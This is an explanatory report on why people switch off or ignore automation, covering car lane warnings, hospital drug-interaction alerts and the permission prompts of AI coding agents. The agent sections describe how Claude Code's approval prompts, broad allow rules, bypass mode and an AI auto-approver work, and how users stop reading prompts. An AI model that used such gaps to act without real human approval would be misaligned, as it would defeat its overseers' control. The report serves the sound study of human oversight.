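# Why people switch off or ignore automation, and what that means for human oversight of AI agents

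## What does it mean to switch off or ignore automation?

Automation is a machine doing a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. The task may be as large as landing an aircraft or as narrow as watching for one kind of danger and sounding an alert. People often switch automation off, leave it on but ignore it, or never start using it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this disuse when the automation could have helped, and they have written about it in aviation, manufacturing, transport and medicine. Disuse now matters for AI agents too, because their makers often rely on the user to approve an agent's actions one at a time.

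A lane departure warning sounds when a car leaves its lane with the turn signal off. A driver who seldom signals on an empty road will keep hearing it during deliberate lane changes. After some weeks, the driver may press the button that turns the system off, and in many cars it then stays off on every later trip. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported in *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* that many drivers shut these systems off because they find them annoying.

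Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, and the agent keeps stopping to ask permission to run a command. The programmer reads the first few requests, then starts approving them without reading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*. One described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

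The driver has got rid of the alert. The programmer still receives every alert and gets nothing from them.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual terms for such cases come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, which describes four ways people deal with automation.

Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off, as when a driver sets the cruise control on a motorway and cancels it in town. Misuse is overreliance, or trusting automation without checking it enough. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, as when some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits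 (Lee and See, 2004). Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who have to work with it. One case in the 1997 paper is a transit railway whose policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a train collision.

Overreliance is a clearer name than misuse, since "misuse" of AI usually means using it to do harm. The 1997 definition includes switching automation off as part of use, so doing so counts as disuse only if the automation would have helped. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) mentions that Ford lets owners of its F-150 pickup turn front crash prevention off because they may mount a plough on the bumper. An owner who does so has a good reason, but a count of switched-off systems would still include that truck.

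Parasuraman and Riley claimed that false alarms, alerts that fire when the danger they signal is absent, commonly cause disuse. Tuning a detector to miss as little as possible produces more false alarms, and when the danger is rare, most alerts can be false even if the detector is sensitive. After enough false alarms, operators respond slowly, ignore the alarm, or physically disable it. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers for much of this, because they often set the trade-off between misses and false alarms without considering how common the danger is.

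The lane warning suggests that the claim is too narrow. The alert the driver silenced was technically correct, since the car did leave its lane without a signal. It was a nuisance alert, one that the user finds unnecessary whether or not it is right. Cox and colleagues attribute the annoyance mainly to how often lane warnings sound in normal driving, which drivers make worse by not using their turn signals. Even if engineers eliminated false alarms, drivers could therefore still switch the warnings off.

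### How an agent asks for permission

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending email, to finish a task. One common kind is the coding agent, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tool that uses a large language model and can call other software to do programming work. The paper cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

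Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because 79% of the developers in that study used it. Suppose a programmer asks it to repair a failing test. The language model inside the agent only proposes an action, such as the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The program around the model determines whether the action goes ahead. It checks the command against the user's saved deny rules, then the rules that always require a prompt, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Commands that only read, such as listing the files in a folder, mostly run without a prompt. For most others, in what Anthropic calls Manual mode, the program pauses and shows a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

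In Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for `npm test` has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four answers. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts for that family of commands, say yes and hand later decisions to an automated reviewer, or say no. After a yes, the command runs, the model receives the result and proposes its next action, and the cycle starts again. A plain no stops the agent's turn, but if the user types a reason with it, the agent receives the reason and keeps working.

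The second answer has the longest-lasting effect. It saves an allow rule, a setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt, and for shell commands the rule applies in every later session on the same project. How much the rule allows depends on its wording. A rule for `git log` followed by a wildcard covers only commands that display a project's history, whereas a rule for `git` followed by a wildcard covers everything the version-control program git can do, including publishing and deleting. But Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show the user everything the rule would allow.

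An approval prompt shows a command but doesn't always show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A programmer could read that prompt carefully and still not know what approving it would allow.

Users who tire of permission prompts can switch to bypass mode, in which the agent acts without them. Programmers also call it "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes its appeal to the number of prompts it avoids, which can be hundreds in a session. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the option that starts Claude Code this way is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine. The first time, a dialog asks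 the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. Claude Code records the acceptance and does not normally show the dialog again. A few prompts remain, notably for commands that would delete the user's home directory, but another setting removes that prompt too.

Claude Code now starts ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode instead of manual mode, so most users begin with a second AI model approving or blocking actions in their place.

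### Two kinds of failure in one click

The programmer who approves an agent's commands without reading them is dealing with two pieces of automation, the approval prompt and the agent. Ignoring the prompt is disuse. Letting a command run unexamined is also overreliance on the agent, unless something else checks the command. The driver who turns off the lane warning shows only disuse, because they steer as before and don't start relying on other automation.

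Two bodies of evidence bear on permission prompts. Research on ignored alarms examines how repetition and needless alerts affect attention, while research on overreliance examines how people monitor a machine that is nearly always right. In the flight-simulator experiments that Parasuraman and Riley describe, people detected over 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring themselves, and far fewer when automation did it and they had other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly everything. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise found that complacency sets in when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A programmer who writes code in one window while an agent works in another is in a similar position.

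Neither body of evidence can be applied to approval prompts without checking that it fits. A lane warning sounds because a sensor has detected something, whereas a prompt in Manual mode appears because the action belongs to a category, so `npm test` triggers one just as a command that wipes a disk does. Because the prompt isn't based on an estimate of danger, someone has to decide which actions were dangerous before anyone can calculate its false alarm rate. A driver can also ignore a warning and keep driving, but a prompt stops the work until the user answers, and saying yes gets the work moving again. Users may approve some prompts out of impatience alone, whatever they think of the prompts' value.

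The studies of overreliance have the opposite gap. People in the simulator had to notice a fault that nothing pointed out to them, whereas a permission prompt shows the risky command and pauses until the person responds, which should help. But prompts also interrupt other work, and they appear dozens of times. Older results from cockpits cannot settle whether the help outweighs the interruption and repetition, so experiments on the prompts themselves are needed.

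Approving an agent's action without reading it is not always a mistake. Three of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention when the agent runs in a controlled environment, where it can do little harm, and that seems reasonable. Others let the agent finish, then inspect its work. Checking afterwards is still oversight, but Wu and colleagues point out that it can miss harm that leaves no trace in the finished code, such as when a command deletes data or a file read exposes a password.

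Whoever designed the system may also be partly at fault. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." If so, the user's role has become a by-product of the machine's design, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley meant by "abuse". They say abuse tends to promote both overreliance and disuse.

### Settings, logs and questionnaires

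Researchers have three main ways of finding out how much disuse there is, and each errs in its own direction.

Researchers can inspect settings directly. From August to October 2023, observers working for Cox and colleagues visited ten car dealerships around Washington, DC, and recorded which safety features were on in vehicles that owners had brought in for service. The results therefore didn't depend on drivers' memories or their desire to make a good impression. However, the method works only for systems that keep their last setting when the engine restarts. The team could record lane systems in 2,384 vehicles but front crash prevention in only 293, because carmakers had mostly made it impossible to turn off front crash prevention permanently. Some Mazdas also had a button that disabled the lane system for a single trip, and observers at a dealership couldn't see whether drivers used it.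 Excluding those cars changed the share of active lane systems only from 87% to 85%.

Settings don't show whether people pay attention to the automation. A driver who leaves a warning on but ignores it counts as a user, and so does one who has never opened the menu and still has the factory setting. Inspecting settings therefore tends to understate disuse. With AI agents, it can also overstate disuse. A programmer who has saved a narrow rule allowing a harmless command appears to have relaxed supervision, while one who approves every prompt without reading it appears to be supervising fully.

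Logs of behaviour can show whether a system was on around the time it was needed. In *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, Lauren Firey of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used data recorders from Hondas and Acuras in 150 crashes and found the lane system on in 73. The recorders also show whether a system was giving a warning in the last five seconds before the crash. But the sample includes only cars that crashed. If a safety system prevents crashes, cars that had it on will be underrepresented, and disuse will look more common than it is. Firey did not assess why drivers had a system on or off.

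Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which is the best-known log figure for agents. Logs like this don't show whether users read a prompt before approving it. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. The figure also leaves out users who have moved to bypass mode, since their sessions produce hardly any prompts, and the users who remain are probably more patient. Anthropic published the figure while arguing for a product change that would replace the prompts, which is a minor reason for caution.

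Asking people is the cheapest of the three methods and the only one that can reveal their reasons, but people tend to describe their own behavior too favorably. In the survey that followed the interviews by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. A third admitted to having grown less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about seven types of action separately, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. A person could truthfully give both answers, even though they seem to conflict.

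People can also be wrong about plain facts. The AAA Foundation, an American traffic-safety charity, analysed answers from 1,212 vehicle owners and warned that some might have misreported which technologies their cars had. Respondents also click through questionnaires, much as they click through prompts. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, 251 of them because they were finished too fast.

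The methods work better together. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, an earlier IIHS study of 983 vehicles with lane systems, recorded the settings at service departments and linked them to surveys of the owners, to compare drivers' opinions of the lane system with whether it was switched on.

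## How often do drivers turn off safety features?

Drivers leave most crash avoidance features on, with the exception mainly of lane systems. Researchers who inspected cars found 13% to 67% of lane systems switched off, depending on the cars and the year. Survey results vary even more, because drivers who say they switch a feature off may do it on every trip or once a month.

### Cars brought in for service

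In the summer of 2015, IIHS researchers spent about four weeks at two Honda dealerships, recording which systems were on in cars that owners brought in for service. They found 265 cars with both lane departure warning and forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. The lane warning was on in 87 of them (33%), while the collision warning was on in all but one. The lane warning was on more often in Accords than in Odyssey minivans, but still in only about 40% of Accords.

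Nearly all of these drivers had left one warning on, so they did not object to warnings in general. Either they disliked something about the lane warning, or it was easier to turn off.

For a 2017 report, IIHS checked 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers and found lane systems turned on in 51% of them. Other kinds of crash avoidance systems were on in 90% or more. The increase from 33% in the first study is weak evidence of a change over time, because that study covered only one make.

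By contrast, Cox and colleagues found lane systems switched on in 87% of the vehicles they observed in 2023, with rates from 56% to 99% depending on the manufacturer. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the vehicles, and rates by manufacturer ranged from 86% to 100%.

All three studies covered only systems that keep their last setting, so a driver whose lane system was off at the dealership might have turned it off that morning or in the first week of ownership.

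### Steering, sound and menus

Some lane systems only warn the driver, while others also steer the car gently back when it starts to drift, which the industry calls lane departure prevention. In both of the larger studies, drivers were more likely to leave a system on if it could steer. Warning-only systems were the most common type in the 2017 report but were down to 1% of vehicles by 2023.

According to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), steering help was active in 76% of the vehicles. In another 11%, the driver had kept the warning on but turned the steering off. The 87% includes both groups, so 76% is the better measure of how many of these cars would have steered themselves back into their lane.

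The kind of alert also mattered. In the 2017 report, 54% of the warning systems that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were on, compared with 46% of those that made a sound. By 2023, four of the six manufacturers in the sample either relied mainly on vibration or let drivers choose it. The other two still used lights and sounds, and IIHS found that their lane systems were turned on substantially less often.

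Lane systems were also more likely to be on when they took more effort to switch off. In the 2017 report, a single button controlled most of the systems, but Volvo XC90 drivers had to go through several steps in a menu, and the system was on in 86% of those cars. In the 2023 sample, menus controlled the lane system in a little more than half of the vehicles, and those systems were more likely to be on than the ones with a button.

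Speed warnings, which alert a driver who exceeds the speed limit, show the widest gap. Cox and colleagues found visual speed warnings on in 71% of vehicles, but among cars that also offered an audible warning, only 14% had the sound on. Annoyance may not explain the whole difference. IIHS suggests that carmakers could encourage use by delivering cars with speed warnings enabled, which implies that some cars arrive with them off. An observer at a dealership can't tell whether an owner turned the sound off or never turned it on.

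The more popular version is purely visual, and IIHS notes that drivers can easily miss it. Audible alerts, by contrast, do reduce speeding. A feature can have a high use rate partly because it is easy to ignore.

### Why the rise to 87% has no single cause

The three studies don't show what caused the 36-point rise since the 2017 report, because none of them varied one feature while holding the others fixed. Carmakers added steering help, moved controls into menus and offered vibration over the same few years. The Volvo combined steering help with a menu control, so its 86% can't be credited to either one. The sample also changed, from nine manufacturers to six, and drivers may have grown used to the technology. The studies therefore don't justify recommending any single improvement, such as vibration, to every designer.

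Aimee Cox, who led the 2023 study, said in the IIHS release that carmakers had made lane systems slightly harder to switch off and "a lot less annoying". Making a warning less annoying gives drivers less reason to switch it off. Hiding the switch in a menu leaves the warning just as annoying, so a driver who would once have pressed a button may now put up with the beeping and stop listening. Both changes raise the number of cars seen at dealerships with the system on, but only making the warning less annoying clearly makes it more useful.

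Cox and colleagues observed cars only at branded dealerships around one city, so their sample leaves out people who use independent garages, and those people probably drive older cars on average. Observers at service visits also see each car only once, so they can't tell whether the owner of a new car is about to lose patience with the system.

### A year of driving in General Motors cars

Following the same cars for months avoids some of these problems. *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) tracked the cars of 1,958 consenting owners in 48 US states for about a year. The cars were 2013 Chevrolet Equinoxes, Cadillac SRXs and Cadillac XTSs, and General Motors' OnStar service transmitted their settings, mileage and details of each alert. The researchers could therefore measure how much driving took place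 with a system off and how many owners had it off on a given day.

Lane departure warning was off for 71% of driving time in the Equinox, which could only warn drivers with beeps. Cadillac drivers could choose between beeps and seat pulses, and they chose seat pulses 90% of the time. With seat pulses selected, lane departure warning was off for 38% of driving time. The forward collision alert was off less, for 17% of driving time in the Equinox and 6% in Cadillacs set to seat pulses.

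Flannagan and colleagues conclude that the vibrating seat makes drivers more willing to accept both systems. It probably does, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap for lane warnings is 33 percentage points in their study and only 8 in the IIHS comparison of vibration with sound. Cadillac buyers may differ from Chevrolet buyers, and the Cadillac drivers had also picked their own type of alert, which may have made them more tolerant of it.

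The contrast between the two warnings is easier to interpret because both were in the same cars. When turned on, the lane warning gave a median of 37 alerts per 100 miles. Over the same distance, the collision system at its most sensitive setting gave about one urgent alert and eight milder ones for following too closely. Drivers could choose a later alert timing, which halved the urgent alerts and nearly eliminated the milder ones. The lane warning could only be turned on or off.

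Most of the urgent collision alerts weren't needed either. Only about a fifth came as the car approached a vehicle that was slowing or had stopped. In the other cases, such as when the driver was already changing lanes, the driver usually needed to do little or nothing. Drivers still kept the system on for most of their driving. This suggests that people will tolerate a fairly high proportion of needless alerts if the total number is low, although they may also tolerate more of them from a system that helps them avoid hitting another car.

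The cars kept recording lane alerts when the warning was off, but drivers didn't receive them. The median rate was 48 alerts per 100 miles with the warning off and 37 with it on. Drivers who crossed the lines most may have been more likely to turn the warning off, or drivers may have become less careful once it was off.

The share of driving with the lane warning off rose until about 10,000 miles, or roughly a year of driving, and then levelled out. By then most drivers had settled on leaving it on or off. People who drove more each month were also more likely to switch it off. A dealership count that includes many nearly new cars will therefore show more systems on than a count of the same cars a year later. The 2023 study included some of that year's models.

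Drivers who turned the collision alert off began to brake only 0.11 seconds later, on average, than drivers who used the most sensitive setting. In the situations that matter most for preventing rear-end crashes, the difference was 0.07 seconds, or about seven feet at 70 mph. These averages come mostly from braking that ended without incident, so they are weak evidence about the rare occasion when a driver is looking away and only the alert makes them look up.

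A feature can also go unused without anyone switching it off. Drivers have to engage Super Cruise, a later General Motors system, before it steers and controls speed on mapped motorways while they watch the road with their hands free. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, found that it was used at least once in 14 months in 72% of the equipped cars that had been on a motorway, and that it covered 18% of the distance driven on those roads. Super Cruise is as much a convenience as a safety feature, so drivers may lose nothing by not using it. But a count of switched-off systems would miss the 28% of cars in which it was never used.

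### What German truck drivers reported

Many truck drivers say they switch off driver assistance systems. The German Road Safety Council (DVR) commissioned a survey of 507 truck drivers, and trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* reports that 19% switched systems off frequently and another 40% occasionally. Most of the coverage cited the combined figure of 59%. Two years earlier, the insurer Allianz had found similar rates among truck and van drivers, which CV Show News' *Drivers are switching off useful safety systems* (2024) gives as 50% in Germany and 54% in the UK.

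Lane keeping was again the least popular system, at 56%. Speed assistance followed at 16% and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, at 15%. Turning assistants were at 8% and emergency braking at about 5%.

Sources describe the 56% differently. DVR (2026) writes that these drivers regularly deactivate lane keeping. In *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) says only that they turn it off, while trans.info reports that they do not use it regularly. Someone who switches it off once a month for roadworks fits ETSC's description but perhaps neither of the others. DVR's wording is also hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that only 19% frequently switch off any system.

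The five percentages also add up to almost exactly 100, which would be a coincidence if drivers could name more than one system. Drivers may instead have been asked which one system they turn off most. If so, the 5% for emergency braking counts only those who turn it off more than any other system, and the proportion who disable it could be higher.

The evidence is clearer on why drivers turn these features off than on how often they do. About 53% of the drivers felt bothered or distracted by warnings, interventions or false alarms, and just under 37% tended not to trust the systems, yet almost 80% considered them useful. DVR adds that drivers don't use lane keeping when they can't see its benefit, don't understand why it steps in, or feel patronised by it.

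Both ETSC and trans.info put much of the blame on poor training. About 32% of the drivers had received no instruction, 45% had only informal tips from colleagues, and 24% had completed official training. Improving training is sensible, but the published figures don't compare how often trained and untrained drivers switch the systems off. Training could help drivers who don't understand why the steering wheel is moving, but it would do less for those who understand the system and are tired of the beeping.

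### One in five Australians, or three in five

*Car safety features giving Aussie drivers the ick* (2025), published by the insurer AAMI, reports that one in five Australian drivers had turned safety features off. In a survey for IAG, Australia's largest general insurer, 60% had. The polling company Pureprofile ran both surveys online, in June and August 2025, with about 2,000 respondents each.

The two surveys, two months apart, differ because they sampled different groups, rather than because Australian drivers changed their habits. AAMI surveyed car drivers in general, including those whose cars had nothing to switch off, while IAG's respondents all drove vehicles with the features, according to Paint & Panel. If a third of AAMI's respondents had such a vehicle, then 20% of the whole sample would be 60% of that third, and the two surveys would agree. AAMI's release does not give the actual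 proportion, but a third is a plausible assumption. Hines, in *New IAG study*, cites a projection that about 40% of vehicles on Australian roads will have these systems by 2031.

The best-known Australian figure for lane systems is misreported in a similar way. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025) write in *Driver assist technology saves lives* that nearly 45% of drivers have turned lane keeping off. The number appears to come from AAMI, which gave it only for the one in five drivers who had switched a safety feature off. About 9% of all drivers would then have turned lane keeping off.

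Even within the IAG survey, the answer depends on the wording. Sixty per cent of respondents turned features off, and 57% used them regularly. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must do both. Quoting only one of the figures can make the result sound alarming or reassuring. Insurance News' *Call for driver training as high-tech safety features prove a turn-off* also quotes the research report as saying that "almost half" regularly turn features off.

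In AAMI's survey, 69% of the drivers who had switched something off called the features annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23% said they didn't need them, and 13% didn't trust them. In the IAG research, distracting alerts were the main barrier to use, and Insurance News also reports a fear of losing control when the car takes over, particularly with lane keeping. Haghani and colleagues write that lane keeping tugs the wheel against the driver's hands, and that on winding roads or faded markings it may do so when no correction is needed. Tests by Australasia's car safety assessment programme found that some vehicles steer abruptly and are hard to override.

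These complaints qualify the American finding that drivers prefer lane systems that steer. Drivers may welcome steering help when it is gentle and mostly right, but otherwise like it less than a warning beep. The IIHS studies compared whole categories of system, so they could not distinguish systems that steer well from those that steer badly.

IAG's researchers also took 50 people out in three vehicles to try six systems under supervision. Hines reports that the share who saw no barrier to using them rose from 8% before the drive to 18% after it. The other 82% still saw at least one barrier, even after about an hour of personal attention that few car buyers will get. IAG's head of research says in Torquecafe that lane keeping drew the most complaints and was the system participants were most likely to switch off.

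IAG commissioned an estimate that 7,850 casualties could be prevented if all cars had the systems and drivers left them on. The headline above Hines's article says that drivers could prevent that many by keeping the systems on, but much of the benefit would come from fitting them to cars that lack them. The estimate therefore does not show how many people are hurt because a driver switched a system off.

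A survey and an inspection can also give very different results for the same driver. Suppose someone turns lane keeping off every Sunday on a winding road and turns it back on afterwards. If asked in a survey whether they switch features off, they would truthfully say yes. An observer at a dealership on Tuesday would find the system on, and a year of data from the car would show it off for a small share of the driving. An Australian driver might not even need to turn it back on. Haghani and colleagues point out that lane keeping in most modern cars there usually comes back on at the next start. A service-desk count of such cars would show nearly every system on, however often the drivers turned it off.

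## How often do clinicians override medical alerts, and are they wrong to?

Clinicians override about four in five drug interaction alerts, and experts who review the overrides often agree with them. Estimates of how often they agree range from almost never to nearly always, depending on the hospital, the alert and the rules the experts apply. Doctors usually can't turn these alerts off the way drivers can turn off alerts in their cars, so disuse in a hospital mostly means clicking past them.

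### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and a database of known problems, such as allergies, excessive doses, and drug interactions. If it finds a match, it shows the doctor an alert. An interruptive alert stops the order until the doctor responds. A passive alert appears as text beside the order, and the doctor can continue without responding.

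*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes the drug interaction alerts at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. If the hospital rates an interaction "very severe", the doctor must type a reason and confirm it with a password before the order can go ahead. A "severe" interaction produces a pop-up that needs no justification, and the rest appear only in a bar that the doctor can consult. The Boston-area practices studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) had a stricter system, in which a prescriber who got a top-level alert had to discontinue the interacting drug to proceed.

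Overrides, where clinicians go ahead despite an alert, are harder to count than they seem. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases, and the most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. A clinician who measures again before changing a patient's drugs has arguably taken the alert seriously, but is counted the same as one who ignored it.

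Logs can also miss overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, read the records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. According to the log, doctors had heeded 182 of them. But in many of these cases, the doctor had deleted the order when the alert appeared and entered the same order again within 48 hours. The team reclassified at least 155 of the 182 as overrides for this reason.

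### What an 80% override rate can and can't show

The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Override rates can be higher when other types of medication alerts are included. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98%.

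A high override rate may reflect bad alerts rather than careless doctors. A doctor who overrides 80% of alerts has made no mistakes if those are exactly the needless ones, but is dangerous if every alert is right. To tell which is happening, someone has to review the individual patients' cases, as pharmacists at Leuven did. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

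### Leuven's most serious alerts

Between January 2019 and January 2021, doctors at the Leuven hospital wrote about 4.2 million prescriptions and received 38,409 alerts for very severe drug interactions. They overrode 88.2% of these alerts, even though a group of the hospital's own physicians and pharmacists had decided which interactions counted as very severe.

Half of the alerts concerned a newer oral anticoagulant prescribed with another anticoagulant, usually a type of heparin. Taking both at once can cause serious bleeding. But the software flagged any two interacting drugs prescribed within seven days of each other, even if the patient had stopped one before starting the other. Doctors often switch patients between these drugs, and they usually typed "no concurrent therapy" as their reason for overriding the alert. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and found that the patient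 was due to receive both drugs at once in 88 cases, or 1.1%.

Another 32% of the alerts were about pairs of drugs that can lengthen the QT interval, a measurement from a heart tracing that signals a risk of cardiac arrest when it is too long. The software didn't use the patient's own measurement. Doctors explained that the interval was normal, or that they were already monitoring it. The pharmacists made a recommendation after only 3.7% of the overrides they reviewed in this group.

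Across all drug interactions, the pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and advised a change in 453 cases (3.2%). Doctors accepted 79.2% of that advice, but only 11.8% of the software's alerts. So they were willing to take advice about interactions when it came from a pharmacist who had checked the patient's record and wrote only if something looked wrong.

The 3.2% is reassuring about the doctors, but 453 cases in two years is still more than four a week at one hospital, each after a doctor had typed a justification. The risk also varied between drugs in ways that override rates didn't reflect. Doctors overrode 86.6% of alerts about certain statins taken with macrolide antibiotics, slightly below the average for all alerts. Yet pharmacists advised a change after 12.6% of the overrides they reviewed for that combination, compared with about 1% for the anticoagulants. A hospital that chose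 which alerts to remove by override rate alone could easily remove the wrong ones.

Van De Sijpe and colleagues also surveyed the doctors. About one in ten replied, and the 173 whose answers counted may have been more interested in the system than the other doctors were. Of the 173, 88% rated the system moderately to very useful. Fifty-six named the anticoagulant alert as the least useful, and 53 named it as the most useful. Both opinions are reasonable, because the alert concerned a grave danger but usually appeared when that danger was absent.

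### Who decides whether an override was appropriate?

To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers usually write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier studies. A pharmacist or doctor then applies them to the patient's record, and a second reviewer often checks some or all of the cases. Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of overrides in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020). The share of drug interaction overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

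Differences between hospitals and alerts explain some of that range, but so do the criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate. Two studies of outpatient alerts in Boston covered the same three years, shared several authors and found that clinicians overrode about 60% of drug interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 12% of those overrides appropriate in one study and 68.2% in the other. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores show that the reviewers in each study applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

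The 68.2% figure comes from Slight and colleagues, and it depends heavily on how they defined an appropriate override. They selected the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides from each, 496 in all. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug combinations. For instance, they classed sildenafil with nitroglycerin as inappropriate because the two together can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. After this screening, 338 overrides counted as appropriate.

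A pharmacist then read the records of those 338 to see whether prescribers had done what they said they would. A prescriber who had chosen "will monitor as recommended" had to order the right test within three days for methotrexate and two weeks for digoxin. Only 43 of the 121 who had promised monitoring followed through. Across all the reasons, prescribers carried out the desired action in 214 cases. The share of overrides that were appropriate falls from 68% to 43% if prescribers must also have done the promised follow-up, in addition to choosing an acceptable drug combination. The sample came from the heaviest overriders, so neither figure describes a typical prescriber.

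The reasons clinicians select for overriding alerts are weak evidence on their own. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons on the menus of ten American sites, with between 3 and 100 at each site. Many sites included some reasons unrelated to drug interactions. Busy clinicians may pick any reason that dismisses the alert.

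Park and colleagues judged separately whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor responded appropriately. Only 7.3% of the alerts were relevant, and 92.4% of the responses were appropriate. Doctors responded appropriately to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, but this barely lowered the overall rate because nearly all the alerts were irrelevant. The 28 cases are few, the reviewers agreed only weakly (kappa 0.47 for relevance and 0.28 for responses), and the team deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode. Even so, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch a rare danger.

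Despite these problems, judgements about whether an override was appropriate do seem to have some validity. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed also examined harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

### A genetic alert that clinicians usually accepted

Clinicians were much more willing to accept a genetic-testing alert at Sanford Health, an American health system. Some people have variants of the CYP2C9 gene that make them break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers slowly, so the drug builds up in their blood. The alert appeared when a clinician prescribed one of these painkillers to a patient whose test results showed such a variant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians accepted the alert in 1,479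 of 2,361 cases (62.6%).

The patient's prescription history made the biggest difference to whether clinicians accepted an alert. They accepted 96.1% of alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for these painkillers, but only 25.1% for patients whose last one was less than 409 days old. They may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug without trouble could continue, which is also a common reason for overriding drug interaction alerts. That reasoning is sensible for some side effects, but less so for the stomach bleeding that can follow long use at high doses. The alert used the patient's genes but not their past prescriptions, which Massmann and colleagues suggest adding.

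A high acceptance rate needs the same scrutiny as a high override rate. This alert removed the painkiller by default, so accepting it took less effort than keeping the original order. Massmann and colleagues also counted an order for any other painkiller, including an opioid, as acceptance, and some patients would probably have received one anyway. Most of the alerts were for people with moderately slow metabolism, for whom guidelines generally recommend changing the dose, yet dose changes made up under 3% of responses. Patient-specific information probably did make the alert more persuasive, but we can't tell from the 62.6% acceptance rate how much of the effect came from better information and how much from the default.

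### Alert fatigue is rarely defined

Researchers often attribute overrides to alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition under which a physician responds less and less to a type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. A single override rate can't show this change over time. The same review cites a study of two large medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue could explain that rise, but the alerts could also have become less relevant.

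Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Most of the others reported alert counts, override rates or acceptance rates without explaining what level would indicate fatigue.

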